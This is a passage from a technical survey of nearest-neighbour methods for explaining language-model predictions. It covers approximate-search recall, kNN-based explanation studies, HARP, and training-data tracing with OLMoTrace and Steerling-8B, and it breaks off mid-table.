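Zhang and Miller measured how recall varies between datasets and between queries. They built HNSW indexes for two collections and set ef equal to k, the number of neighbours requested, which some search engines do by default. On 1.8 million 100-dimensional word vectors from GloVe, average recall for the 100 nearest neighbours was 69%. On 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a web-search dataset, average recall was 94%, even though the vectors had 1,536 dimensions and each search requested 1,000 neighbours. The number of dimensions therefore doesn't reliably predict how hard a collection is to search, and a setting that works on one collection may fail on another.

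Doubling ef raised average recall on MS MARCO to 97%, but about 1,000 of the 6,900 queries still had a recall below 90%, so roughly one user in seven would have received a noticeably worse list than average. Over 4,000 queries had already done well at the lower setting, and the extra work was mostly wasted on them.

Zhang and Miller choose ef separately for each query. Their method, Ada-ef, first visits a limited number of vectors and records their distances from the query. It compares these with an estimate of how all the distances from that query are distributed, then uses the result to decide how long the list must be to reach a target recall. They report that it reaches the target while answering queries up to four times faster than earlier methods that used machine learning to decide when to stop. It works with existing HNSW indexes, so a tool could adopt it without rebuilding its index.

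Most benchmarks run a fixed set of queries at many settings and plot recall against speed. Spotify's documentation refers readers to one of these, ann-benchmarks, and calls Annoy "fairly competitive", especially at higher precision. Bernhardsson also helped create that benchmark. HNSW libraries are among its strongest performers. These curves help people choose a library, but Zhang and Miller object that they don't show which setting to use on new data, because measuring recall requires knowing the exact answer.

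Good benchmark results also don't guarantee that a graph search will always be fast and accurate. In 2023 Piotr Indyk and Haike Xu constructed datasets on which HNSW and other popular graph indexes had to examine a large share of the points to find the nearest neighbours. Ordinary embeddings are unlikely to resemble these datasets.

### What a missed neighbour does to an explanation

An index returns a full list even when it misses a neighbour, and nothing on the screen shows the omission. If a user asks for 25 examples and the recall is 0.9, an average of two or three true neighbours are missing, and the next closest vectors that the search found take their places.

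For many purposes, missing a few of the nearest examples makes little difference. A user who wants to know what kind of text the model treats as similar will probably draw the same conclusion from the 27th nearest example as from the 20th. The listed distances are also accurate, provided the tool computed them from the original vectors.

An approximate index is riskier when a conclusion depends on something being absent from the training set, such as a near-copy of a test question or any example of a rare construction. If the search returns nothing similar, the training set may contain no match, or the index may have missed one. A single miss can reverse the conclusion, so high average recall is only weak reassurance. An exact search is worth the wait in such cases, even if it takes several minutes.

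An index can also miss more neighbours for the inputs that users most want to investigate. An unusual input has few similar examples in the training set, so its nearest neighbours tend to be farther away, and a hash index is more likely to miss them. In the table for hashing, the search finds 98.6% of neighbours at 18 degrees but only 44% at 45 degrees. If a tool then counts how many of an unusual input's neighbours have a given label, it is counting from an incomplete sample.

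High recall doesn't guarantee useful examples either. Zhang and Miller mention hubs, which are vectors that appear among the nearest neighbours of many unrelated vectors. An exact search returns hubs too, because they are close by the chosen measure. If the same training example keeps appearing for very different inputs, it is probably a hub and of little use for explaining any one of them. Recall also doesn't measure whether the tool stored vectors from a suitable layer of the model.

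### Checking an index against exact search

Anyone with access to the stored vectors can measure recall directly by comparing the index's results with those of an exact search. A tutorial for Gensim, a library for working with word vectors, looks up the words closest to "science" with a 100-tree Annoy index, repeats the lookup without the index and prints both lists. This comparison can reveal a badly broken index, but one word is too small a sample to estimate recall.

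A better check uses a few hundred queries of the kind users will make, such as datapoints from the evaluation set. Vectors already in the index make the test too easy, since each has itself as a neighbour at distance zero. For each query, the program finds the exact k nearest neighbours by comparing the query with every vector in the index, then counts how many of them the index returned. It should report the lowest recalls as well as the average, because Zhang and Miller's results varied so much between queries. If the recalls are too low, the user can raise search_k in Annoy, ef in HNSW or the number of clusters searched in an inverted file, and run the check again.

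The exact search in this check is practical even for large collections. For 200 queries and a million vectors of 768 numbers, it takes about 154 billion multiplications, which a modern processor can do in seconds or a few minutes. For 11 billion vectors, the slow part is reading 45 terabytes, but one pass is enough because the program can compare each vector with all 200 queries as it reads it. The exact search needs the original vectors. If the builder kept only the compressed codes, the check can show what the index misses among the codes but not the errors caused by the compression.

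Duplicates can make the index look less accurate than it is. Training sets often contain many copies of the same text, and if 40 copies tie for 25 places, the index and the exact search may return different copies. A program that compares identifiers would count these as misses. To avoid this, it can count a returned vector as correct if it is at least as close to the query as the true 25th neighbour.

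Because Annoy splits the data at random, two indexes of the same data can also return different neighbours for the same query. Anyone who publishes a list of retrieved examples should therefore set the random seed before building the index and record it with the other settings. When an exact search isn't practical, comparing the lists from two seeds is a quick test. If the lists differ a lot, at least one index is missing neighbours, but they can also agree because both indexes miss the same ones.

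## Explaining a prediction by its nearest training examples

Tenney and colleagues used LIT to examine T5, a text generator, on the task of summarising news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They picked a point in the middle of LIT's plot of ROUGE scores, which measure how much a summary overlaps with one that a person wrote. The generated summary contained the phrase "alastair cook was replaces as captain by former captain", which led them to look at the training data. Another panel showed that T5 gave the token "by" a probability of 28.7%.

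To find similar training examples, LIT compared embeddings from T5's decoder, the part of the model that generates the output. In the 25 examples it returned, the word "captain" appeared 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" 3 times. Tenney and colleagues interpret these counts as a "strong prior" towards the faulty phrase, meaning that training had made T5 likely to produce such wording in stories of this kind.

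The counts are weak evidence for that guess, though it is a reasonable one. The search picked these examples because they resembled a story about a cricket captain, so "captain" would probably appear in them often whatever caused the error. Thirty-four occurrences is about 1.4 per example, and Tenney and colleagues give no rate for other cricket stories or for the neighbours of summaries that T5 got right. They also counted the words separately, so we don't know how often "former" came directly before "captain". The 28.7% is the probability of "by", which is a natural word after "replaced as captain". A reader would more likely want an explanation for "former", but they don't report its probability.

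A caption in the same paper describes the retrieved examples as training datapoints "that led to an error", but the case includes no test of that claim. The case loosely follows the steps of Strobelt and colleagues, who used neighbours to rule out possible causes and then forced a different word into the translation to check the remaining cause. A LIT user could similarly delete any mention of a former captain from the article and see whether the phrase goes away. That would test the article's role, but testing the role of the 25 training examples would require training the model without them or estimating the result of doing so.

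### What makes two texts similar

The examples a search returns depend on the vectors in the index. Whoever builds the index decides which vectors to take from the model and how to process them, and users rarely see these decisions.

The user must choose which token to search from. Strobelt and colleagues trained a small model to convert dates and examined its state after the first two letters of "May". The nearest neighbours were split almost equally between dates in May and dates in March, which begins with the same two letters. In a German-to-English model, they searched from the state at "he" and found training sentences in which a form of "speak" came next, so the state already reflected the coming verb. A search from a single token can therefore show what the model is about to write, while a search with one vector for the whole text mostly finds texts on the same topic.

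The choice of layer also affects which training examples are nearest. A classifier's last layers have to separate texts by label, so two texts on different subjects can be close together there because the model gives them the same label. Earlier layers usually keep more of the wording. In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) tried several layers and found that the last one worked best for predicting labels.

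Pooling combines the token vectors of a text into one vector. Mean pooling averages them, max pooling takes the largest value in each position, and some tools use the last token's vector. For a text with the token vectors (1, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2), these methods give (1, 2), (2, 4) and (2, 2). BERT adds a special token to the start of every text, and the classifier uses that token's vector for its prediction. Rajani and colleagues got better results with that vector than with mean or max pooling.

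They also normalised each position of the vector:

h̃ = (h − μ) / (σ + ε)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that position over the training set, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Without this step, a few positions with large values can decide every distance. Suppose the first position has a standard deviation of 10 and the second 0.1. Before normalisation, a vector that differs from the query by 5 in the first position is ten times as far away as one that differs by 0.5 in the second. Afterwards the distances are 0.5 and 5, so the order reverses.

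Subtracting the mean can by itself greatly change which neighbours are nearest. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, so they point in nearly the same direction. If every vector in the collection has a 10 in the first position and the second position averages 0, subtracting the mean leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found a shared component like this in every set of word embeddings they tested. The average vector was between a sixth and a half as long as a typical vector. When it is half as long, two words with nothing else in common still have a cosine of about 0.25. After they subtracted the average, a few directions still accounted for much of the variation, and the top two largely reflected how common a word was. They also removed the strongest directions, roughly one for every hundred dimensions.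 The resulting embeddings' similarity scores agreed better with human ratings of word pairs in 13 of 14 comparisons, and the average gain over all 14 was 1.7 points out of 100.

Counterintuitively, deleting a representation's strongest directions often makes the neighbours it retrieves easier to make sense of. But the model computes with the full vector, so these neighbours reflect its own distances less directly, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a faithful explanation.

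Similarity scores from a separate encoder depend even less on the model under study. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 ways of scoring training examples on 35 fine-tuned models. For each test text, they drew random pairs of training texts and used one method's scores to predict which text in each pair another method would rank higher. Scores from the model's hidden states and scores from separate encoders predicted each other's rankings with an average accuracy of at most 65%, where chance is 50%.

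They also read 60 pairs of neighbour lists to see what the retrieved texts shared. BM25, a word-overlap score that gives more weight to rare words and corrects for document length, often matched texts on boilerplate such as a repeated instruction to play a persona. Some lists retrieved with the last token's hidden state mixed refusals of unsafe requests with questions about the model's knowledge cutoff. These texts differ in topic and wording, but in each the model has to give a stock reply instead of solving a task. A user who expected neighbours on the same subject might dismiss such a list as noise, although it may accurately show how the model groups its inputs.

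### Counting neighbours instead of reading them

In 2018 Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel proposed deep k-nearest neighbours for image classifiers, partly as a defence against altered inputs. Wallace and colleagues adapted it to text the same year. The method passes every training example through the already trained network and stores its representation at several layers, together with the label the network predicted. For a new text, it finds the 75 closest stored examples at each layer and uses their labels to classify the text, instead of using the network's own prediction.

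The share of these neighbours that have the predicted label is the conformity:

conformity(x, y) = (neighbours of x with label y, over all layers) / (k × number of layers)

High conformity means that the text looks like known cases of its label at every layer the method uses. Wallace and colleagues used it in place of the model's confidence in leave-one-out:

score(i) = conformity(x, y) − conformity(x without word i, y)

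Their SNLI classifier contributed two layers, so each prediction had 150 neighbours. Suppose 120 of them have the label "contradiction", for a conformity of 0.80, and only 60 do once "sleeping" is gone. The word then scores 0.40. (These counts are invented.)

Predicting from the nearest neighbours hardly affected accuracy. On SNLI it was 81.0%, compared with 81.2% for the ordinary classifier, and on five other tasks with two types of network the difference was never more than 0.4 points. This suggests that the stored representations contain most of the information needed for classification. However, a conformity score explains the neighbour-based prediction, which can differ from the network's on individual texts even when overall accuracy is the same.

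The resulting salience maps were sparser. In film-review sentences averaging 20 words, conformity highlighted 3.65 words, compared with 5.79 for ordinary leave-one-out and 5.32 for gradients. Conformity was also the only one of the three methods that didn't rank "terribly" as the most negative word, or close to it, in phrases like "terribly wonderful". Wallace and colleagues interpret both results as evidence of higher precision. Part of the sparseness may come from the measure, since deleting a word often leaves the same neighbours in place, which gives that word a score of exactly zero. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that when a review praises a film in four different ways, the map may highlight nothing.

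A test on SNLI gives better support. The researchers took 15 words that Gururangan and colleagues had identified as giveaways for a label, such as "nobody" for contradiction and "tall" for neutral, and checked how highly each method ranked them. Both methods always ranked "nobody" first. Conformity ranked the other 14 higher than confidence did, some by a wide margin. For example, "no" had an average rank of 2.53 with conformity and 5.74 with confidence. If the classifier does rely on these words, as its training data would encourage, conformity is better at detecting them.

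All of this uses the neighbours as votes. Wallace and colleagues also examined whether the neighbours themselves could explain predictions by analogy, which had worked for images. They found no examples a person could interpret for film reviews or SNLI.

### Finding dataset artefacts and wrong labels

Two years later Rajani and colleagues had more success with the larger models BERT and RoBERTa. They also used natural language inference, and gave closer neighbours more say. If dᵢ is the squared distance from the query to neighbour i, after normalisation, the neighbour's weight is

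wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/T)

where the sum covers the k neighbours. The probability of a label is the total weight of the neighbours that have it. The setting T controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose the closest neighbour has a squared distance of 1 and the label "contradiction", and two others have a squared distance of 2 and the label "neutral". With T = 1, "contradiction" wins with 58% of the weight, although it is outnumbered. With T = 10 the weights are nearly equal and "neutral" wins with 64%.

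The neighbours decide only when the model is unsure:

label = the model's top label, if its probability is above τ
label = the neighbours' top label, otherwise

Rajani and colleagues chose τ, T and k on validation data. The improvements in accuracy were mostly small:

| Test data | BERT | BERT with neighbours | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, after training on 1,666 pairs | 75.7% | 75.8% | 82.8% | 82.8% |
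| SNLI with added edited pairs | 70.5% | 71.0% | 76.8% | 77.3% |
| ANLI (pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models) | 47.2% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 47.9% |
| HANS (pairs in which word overlap is misleading) | 52.4% | 52.4% | 59.3% | 59.6% |

BERT's accuracy rose from 18.2% to 24.6% on one group of HANS pairs, where the premise does not entail the hypothesis. Its overall HANS score stayed the same, so its accuracy must have fallen on pairs where the premise entails the hypothesis.

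The method was more useful for debugging. BERT, trained on the 1,666 pairs, wrongly answered "contradiction" when given a sentence about a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumping into the air and another saying that his feet were not touching the ground. The four nearest training pairs all mentioned colours, such as purple shorts and a black dog, and all had the label "contradiction", so BERT may have learned to associate colour words with that label. Photo captions often mention the colour of clothes, though, so four examples could be a coincidence. The researchers therefore ran LIME, which also gave the colour words high scores. This is much stronger evidence, because LIME measures how the model's output changes when words are removed and doesn't use the neighbours. Swapping the colours across many pairs would have been a more direct test.

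They then looked at a remedy that other researchers had proposed. Crowd workers had edited the 1,666 pairs just enough to change the correct label, and the edited pairs brought the training set to 8,330. BERT now answered the question about the jumping man correctly, but its answer for a hypothesis ending "while the other is not" changed from "neutral", which was correct, to "contradiction". All four nearest neighbours contained "not", three of them had the label "contradiction", and LIME again pointed to the same word. Consistent with this, BERT's accuracy on the dataset's entailment pairs with negation was 10% lower after training on the larger set.

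After the extra training, all four neighbours of the jumping man example also contained a negation, as in "The people are not standing", but they had the label "entailment". BERT's use of "not" must therefore depend on the rest of the pair, rather than simply treating the word as a sign of contradiction.

One of the neighbours in the negation case had the wrong label. Its premise describes people looking at things under microscopes and its hypothesis says that they are not, but its label is "entailment". Rajani and colleagues noticed that mislabelled pairs tended to turn up when the neighbours and the model disagreed, and designed a test based on this. They gave wrong labels to 10% of the 1,666 training pairs and trained BERT on all of them. For each validation pair, they flagged the single nearest training pair if its label differed from BERT's prediction for the validation pair.

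The precision was 0.84 and the recall 0.73, averaged over three runs. With about 167 planted errors, that means roughly 145 flagged pairs, of which about 122 are wrong. The usual alternative is to check the examples with the highest training loss first. To find as many errors that way, a person would have to read about 65% of the training set, or nearly 1,100 pairs.

Real label errors are probably harder to find than planted ones, because random changes put obviously wrong labels on easy pairs, whereas annotators are more likely to mislabel ambiguous ones. When Rajani and colleagues applied the method to the larger training set, it found several real mistakes, but some of the flagged labels were right. In one correctly labelled pair, the premise has a man riding a blue truck with a child, and the hypothesis has him on a motorcycle. An almost identical pair has a motorcycle in the premise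 and the opposite label. The crowd workers had created such pairs deliberately, and a method that treats different labels on close neighbours as a sign of error will tend to flag them.

The researchers also tested whether the retrieved examples matter to the model's performance. They found the training pairs that appeared most often among other training pairs' 16 nearest neighbours, removed the top 10% and retrained BERT from the start. Its performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed the same number at random. When they raised the share to 30%, performance fell by another 6%, compared with 4% for random removal.

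They conclude that the prediction for a test example is closely tied to its neighbours. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that frequently retrieved examples are important to the model as a group, because the researchers didn't remove the neighbours of one prediction to see whether that prediction changed.

### HARP: an agent that searches activations

A language model can now read the neighbours and look for a pattern in them. HARP, which Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) describe in *Retrieval is Enough*, names the concepts in one activation, meaning a model's representation at one layer. They passed about 3,900 documents, including web pages, code and scientific papers, through Gemma 2 9B and stored 26 million entries, each holding one token's activation and a snippet of the surrounding text. They subtracted the average activation from each entry. The search ignores the ten strongest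 directions, following Mu and Viswanath, and can also skip entries for punctuation and words like "the", which otherwise crowd out other results.

The agent is GPT-4o mini, and it never sees the text that produced the activation. To find the main concepts it works as follows:

1. It retrieves about ten entries close to the target activation a and reads their snippets.
2. It looks for a theme, such as music, and averages the activations of the snippets that share it. It can subtract the average of snippets that don't. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction u.
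3. It removes that direction from the target: a′ = a − (a · u)u.
4. It searches again with a′. If music has disappeared from the snippets, it accepts the concept and looks for the next theme. If not, it builds a better direction or removes several at once.

Step 4 improves on reading a single list of neighbours because the agent can discover its mistakes. But the step shows only that the theme no longer appears in the neighbour list, not that the model used the theme. The agent's instructions also require it to produce a fixed number of concepts and to keep a concept that fails the check if it can't find a better version.

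Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with two methods that need training. One was a large sparse autoencoder, with a language model reading the labels of its active features. The other was an activation oracle, a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. The main test used 200 summaries of US bills and 200 short Wikipedia texts. Balasubramanian and Feizi averaged the activations across each passage and asked each method for five concepts. A language model judged how much of each passage the five concepts covered, and HARP's coverage was 1.6 to 1.9 times that of the other methods.

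On the bills, however, HARP did badly at first because the database contained few legal documents. The researchers added some, none of them from the test set, and the results recovered. They present this as an advantage, since the other two methods would need retraining to cover a new field. That is true, but HARP was also given extra documents on the test's subject, and the other methods were not. A user with an unfamiliar activation may not know which documents the database lacks.

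The results on the other tasks were closer:

| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a given concept, all comparison texts | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| Detecting a given concept, closely related comparison texts | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Guessing a secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Inferring the user's gender | 94% | 91% | 72% |

Each detection figure is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so random guessing would give 0.5. For the secret-word task, other researchers had trained 20 copies of the model to give hints about a word without saying it. HARP made a single search and guessed the word from the theme of the neighbours. A judge also accepted closely related guesses, such as "fire" for "flame". The oracle did better than HARP on this task, although the abstract lists it among those where HARP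 outperforms the other methods.

The title, *Retrieval is Enough*, also overstates the case because HARP handles concept detection and gender without searching the database. The agent writes pairs of sentences that differ in the concept, runs them through the model and takes the difference between the average activations. This technique is old and effective, but its success doesn't show whether nearest neighbours are useful. The evidence for retrieval comes from the concept lists and the secret words.

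Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, got a less favourable result for neighbours. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to describe features of its own representations, using existing feature labels as training data. For comparison, they copied the label of the most similar training feature to each new feature. A language model scored both sets of descriptions against the existing labels. The trained model averaged 76.2 out of 100, and copying averaged 58.5. When trained on 0.8% of the training features, the model scored about 54.

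The two studies used different models and tasks, and copying one label is much cruder than HARP's method. An agent that reads ten snippets can notice what they share and ignore a misleading one. Still, Li and colleagues' result is evidence against the suggestion that trained explainers mostly look up what was in their training data. Their model did considerably better than the simplest form of lookup, with far fewer examples.

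### Building the neighbours into the model

In all these methods the search happens after training, and the model would make the same prediction if the index didn't exist (except where Rajani and colleagues let the neighbours overrule it). Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, tried to make similar cases part of the prediction. Their model, PRISM, learns a bank of prototypes, which are vectors that training pulls towards groups of real token representations. For each new token it picks the few prototypes most similar to the last layer's representation z and writes

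z = a₁p₁ + … + aₖpₖ + r

where pᵢ is a prototype, aᵢ is its similarity to z (never negative) and r is whatever the prototypes leave out. Multiplying both sides by the output matrix splits every token's score into one contribution per prototype plus a remainder. Given a children's story in which something broken "can be fixed with a little", a user can see which prototypes favour "glue" and which favour "love", and read the training passages closest to each. Turning a prototype down makes its words less likely.

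Ley and colleagues trained versions with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters. The average accuracy of these versions on standard benchmarks was higher than that of ordinary models of the same size or at most 2.5 percentage points lower.

Unlike a list of neighbours, this method gives exact contributions. But the remainder r always makes up the difference, so the sum equals the ordinary output even if the prototypes capture nothing important. The explanation is therefore informative only when r contributes little. It also covers only the last step, because z comes from a standard network whose computation remains opaque. The passages shown are the ones most similar to a prototype, which may not be the ones that shaped it.

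## Tracing generated text to very large training sets

A large language model's training set can contain billions of documents, far more than the collections in the previous section. Two systems search training sets of this size for the likely origins of a response. OLMoTrace finds text with the same wording, and Steerling-8B finds text with a similar meaning. Both systems start searching after the model has finished writing, so the search can't affect the response.

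The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, offers OLMoTrace on its public chat site for its own OLMo models. After the model answers a question, the user can press a button to highlight phrases in the answer that appear word for word in the training data (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). A side panel lists the documents that contain them, each with 80 tokens of text around the match, which the user can expand to 500.

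The training data of OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the largest model covered at launch, contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Nearly all of it is pretraining text, largely from the web. Only 1.6 billion tokens are for post-training, the later stage when developers teach a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

### Finding the longest matches

OLMoTrace works in five steps. The first and main step finds every phrase in the response that also appears in the training data, leaving out phrases that are part of a longer match. A phrase must begin and end with whole words, and a full stop or line break may come only at its end.

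The average response in Liu and colleagues' tests had 458 tokens and therefore about 105,000 possible phrases. Scanning trillions of tokens for each one would take far too long, so the system uses an index known as a suffix array. A suffix is everything from some point in a text to its end. To build the array, a program sorts all the suffixes alphabetically and stores the position where each one starts. Suppose the entire training set is "the dog sat on the mat the dog ran". It has nine suffixes:

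| Rank | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | dog ran |
| 2 | 2 | dog sat on the mat the dog ran |
| 3 | 6 | mat the dog ran |
| 4 | 4 | on the mat the dog ran |
| 5 | 9 | ran |
| 6 | 3 | sat on the mat the dog ran |
| 7 | 7 | the dog ran |
| 8 | 1 | the dog sat on the mat the dog ran |
| 9 | 5 | the mat the dog ran |

The array contains only the middle column, since the program can read the words themselves from the training set.

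Suppose a model writes "the dog sat down on the mat". The program looks up the whole sentence by going to the middle of the sorted list, working out which half the sentence belongs in, and repeating this on that half. The sentence isn't in the training set, but the search still ends where it would be, between ranks 7 and 8. The sentence shares its first two words with rank 7 and its first three with rank 8, so the longest match starting from its first word is "the dog sat".

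The program needs to check only the sentence's two neighbours, because alphabetical order keeps suffixes with the same beginning together. If a more distant suffix began with the same three words as the sentence, every entry in between would too, including the neighbour on that side. So no suffix can share a longer beginning with the sentence than the better-matching neighbour does. If the program couldn't rely on this, it would have to look up "the", "the dog", "the dog sat" and so on until a lookup failed.

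The program does the same from every other word of the response, running the lookups in parallel. In the example, the lookups from "dog" and "sat" find "dog sat" and "sat", which the program drops because they lie inside the earlier match, "the dog sat". The lookup from "down" finds nothing, and the one from "on" finds "on the mat". A second lookup for each of the two remaining matches finds everywhere it occurs.

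Finding the right place among about a trillion entries takes about 40 halvings. Liu and colleagues split their index into 12 parts, and each halving takes two disk reads, so each token of the response needs 40 × 2 × 12 = 960 reads. Their disks can do 80,000 reads a second, so the reads for a 100-token response should take 1.2 seconds. On 98 conversations from Ai2's internal use of the models, finding the matches and fetching the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds per response. The system runs without graphics processors but needs 40 terabytes of fast disk.

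### From matches to a ranked list

Most matches are of no interest. A phrase like "at the end of the" appears in many responses and in millions of documents. The second step therefore selects matches that are long and rare. It multiplies the training-data frequencies of each match's tokens and keeps the matches with the smallest products. Eight common tokens that each make up 1% of the data give 0.01⁸, or 10⁻¹⁶, while three rare tokens that each make up a millionth of it give 10⁻¹⁸, so the shorter phrase ranks higher.

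The number of matches kept is 5% of the number of tokens in the response, or 23 matches for the average response. Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest matches. When they switched to the product, the share of first-listed documents that were on the right topic rose from 57.1% to 64.3%.

In the third step, the system fetches up to ten documents for each match, choosing them at random if there are more. In the fourth step, it merges overlapping matches into one highlight and lists each document only once. Liu (2025) points out in *Going beyond open data* that a highlight can therefore be longer than any matching passage in a single document. If one document contains "born in Charlemagne, Quebec" and another contains "Quebec, Canada, in 1968", the page may highlight "born in Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, in 1968" as though the model had copied it whole.

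The last step ranks the documents by BM25, the word-overlap score from the previous section. A common form of it is

score(D) = Σ IDF(w) × f(w, D) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(w, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / avg)]

IDF(w) = ln[1 + (N − n(w) + 0.5) / (n(w) + 0.5)]

The sum covers each word w in the query, which here is the user's prompt and the model's response together. f(w, D) is the number of times w appears in document D, |D| is the document's length, and avg is the average document length. N is the number of documents, and n(w) is the number that contain w. The parameters k₁ and b are often 1.5 and 0.75.

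IDF gives rare words more weight. Among 100 documents, a word that appears in four of them has a weight of 3.11, and one that appears in 90 has a weight of 0.11. The fraction makes each additional occurrence of a word add less to the score. In a document of average length, one occurrence multiplies the weight by 1, and ten occurrences multiply it by only 2.17. In a document twice as long, one occurrence multiplies it by 0.69, because a long document is more likely to contain any given word by chance.

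OLMoTrace computes these weights from the retrieved documents alone, not the whole training set. The word "Dion" has almost no influence on the order if nearly all of the retrieved documents are about Celine Dion, but if only a few are, it moves those few towards the top. The page then colours each document by relevance level and gives each highlight the level of its most relevant document.

To test the ranking, Liu and colleagues rated documents from 0 to 3 on how well they matched the topic of the conversation. For a question about breast cancer symptoms, a text about heart attack symptoms scores 0, one about cancer in general 1, one about a side effect of breast cancer treatment 2, and one about a symptom specific to breast cancer 3. In the final version, the top-ranked document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. About 37% of the top-ranked documents scored below 2, meaning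 they were off topic or too general.

GPT-4o gave these ratings. A human expert had rated an earlier version at 1.90 and 1.43. GPT-4o rated that version slightly lower, and its scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the expert's. Liu and colleagues then used GPT-4o's ratings to choose the final settings, apparently on the same 98 conversations, so the final figures are probably a little too favorable.

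### What users have found with it

Ai2's OLMo 2 13B gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data stopped in December 2022. Using OLMoTrace, the team found the false date in post-training examples, which a search of the pretraining data alone would have missed. They then removed texts with such dates from the 32B model's post-training data.

Liu and colleagues also suggest using the tool to check facts. When OLMo wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", the panel showed ten documents with the same words. The user can open a document, find the original web page's address and judge whether to trust it. The documents may not be independent sources, because websites copy from each other, and a popular mistake would produce just as many matches. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as citations or as causes of the output.

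Simon Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog, was less impressed. *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which the model had to write a conference biography of him. In its reasoning, the model falsely named him as a co-founder of the AI company Cohere and an employee of Anthropic. The matches included "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", from a text about someone else, and none of the documents he saw had anything to do with him. The model had probably filled a standard biography with wrong details. Exact matching can find sources for the standard phrases, but an invented detail may have no source. If the panel shows no relevant documents, the training data may still contain some, because the second step drops most matches and the documents may word things differently.

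In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) used the same method on a much larger scale. They traced 26,382 English answers that OLMo 2 32B gave to moral dilemmas and found that about 3.1% of the tokens overlapped with the retrieved passages. Correct and incorrect answers had almost the same overlap. Farid and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model abstracts from its training data instead of reproducing it. The low figure is good evidence that the model rarely copied long passages, but weaker evidence of abstraction, since exact matching would miss a moral judgement that the model had taken from a document and reworded.

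Barez and colleagues see a similar limit for translation, poetry and reasoning, where a model draws on many texts at once. In one of their examples, a model wrote a short story in Chinese about a girl who loves reading. OLMoTrace matched a passage about a little princess and her fox to the pretraining data, and a sentence about reading books on technology, psychology and history to the post-training data. The matches don't explain how or why the model combined these pieces.

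When OLMoTrace launched in April 2025, it worked with OLMo 2 32B, OLMo 2 13B and the smaller OLMoE. Ai2 extended it in November 2025 to Olmo 3, which has a pretraining set of 5.9 trillion tokens (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Ai2 added Olmo 3.1 to the same chat site the following month but didn't specify in the announcement whether OLMoTrace covers it. The 4.46-second figure and the relevance scores come from tests with the older models.

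### Searching by meaning in Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B with tokens hidden at random. Its search can find related text even when the wording differs. To prepare for this search, they split 1.5 trillion tokens of training text into about 11 billion chunks, adding whole sentences until a chunk reached 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, as a separate encoder to turn each chunk into an embedding of 1,024 numbers.

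After the model has written a response, the search has five stages:

1. The program splits the response into chunks at the special tokens that mark where each chunk ends.
2. It runs each chunk through Steerling-8B and takes the hidden state of every token, a vector of 4,096 numbers. In this model, the vector is the sum of a part for concepts with human-readable names, a part for unnamed concepts and a remainder.
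3. It averages the token vectors, which gives one vector for the chunk.
4. A small network with about 15 million parameters maps this vector to 1,024 numbers, so that the program can compare it with the stored embeddings.
5. An inverted-file index with product quantization finds the stored chunks with the highest cosine and returns them, with their web addresses where available.

The index takes up 808 gigabytes, about a fiftieth of the disk space that OLMoTrace uses, though it covers only a third as much text.

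The mapping in stage 4 is necessary because the hidden states and the stored embeddings come from different models. Madsen and colleagues trained it to minimise

loss = 1 − cos(ê, e)

where ê is the mapped vector and e is the encoder's own embedding of the same chunk. This choice has an odd consequence. If the mapping were perfect, ê would point in the same direction as e, and the search would return the same chunks as if someone had simply given the response to the encoder. The better the mapping works, the less the results depend on how Steerling-8B represents the text. Although the search begins with the model's hidden states, it is therefore close to an ordinary search for similar documents. Madsen and colleagues are open about this limit and call the method a proxy for influence "rather than a faithful or causal account".

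Madsen and colleagues give only one accuracy figure for the retrieval, and it covers only the index. They searched for 1,000 chunks taken from the index, and 96.8% of them appeared among their own ten nearest neighbours. This is an easy test because the queries were already in the index, and it doesn't cover the hidden states, the averaging or the mapping. They illustrate the method with an example but report no evaluation of whether the chunks it retrieves for real responses are relevant, so there is no figure to compare with OLMoTrace's 1.82 and 1.50.

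### How the two searches fail

An exact search can miss a match after small changes of wording, especially in code, where programmers and models routinely rename things. If a program contains "for user in users: send_invoice(user)" and a model writes it with "client" in place of "user", the search matches only short fragments that also appear in thousands of other programs.

Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, measured how much changing names in a code fragment impairs the search for its source. They cut fragments from a collection of 100,000 pieces of code, replaced some of the recurring names with random strings, and compared how well OLMoTrace and their own hybrid method found the piece each fragment came from. The hybrid uses embeddings to find 100 candidates, then ranks them by the "fingerprints" they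 share with the fragment. Fingerprints are short runs of characters sampled throughout the code, so renaming a variable destroys only those that include its name.

A search scores 1 for a fragment if the true source comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third and so on. The averages, as percentages, were:

| Length of fragment in tokens | OLMoTrace | Hybrid search |
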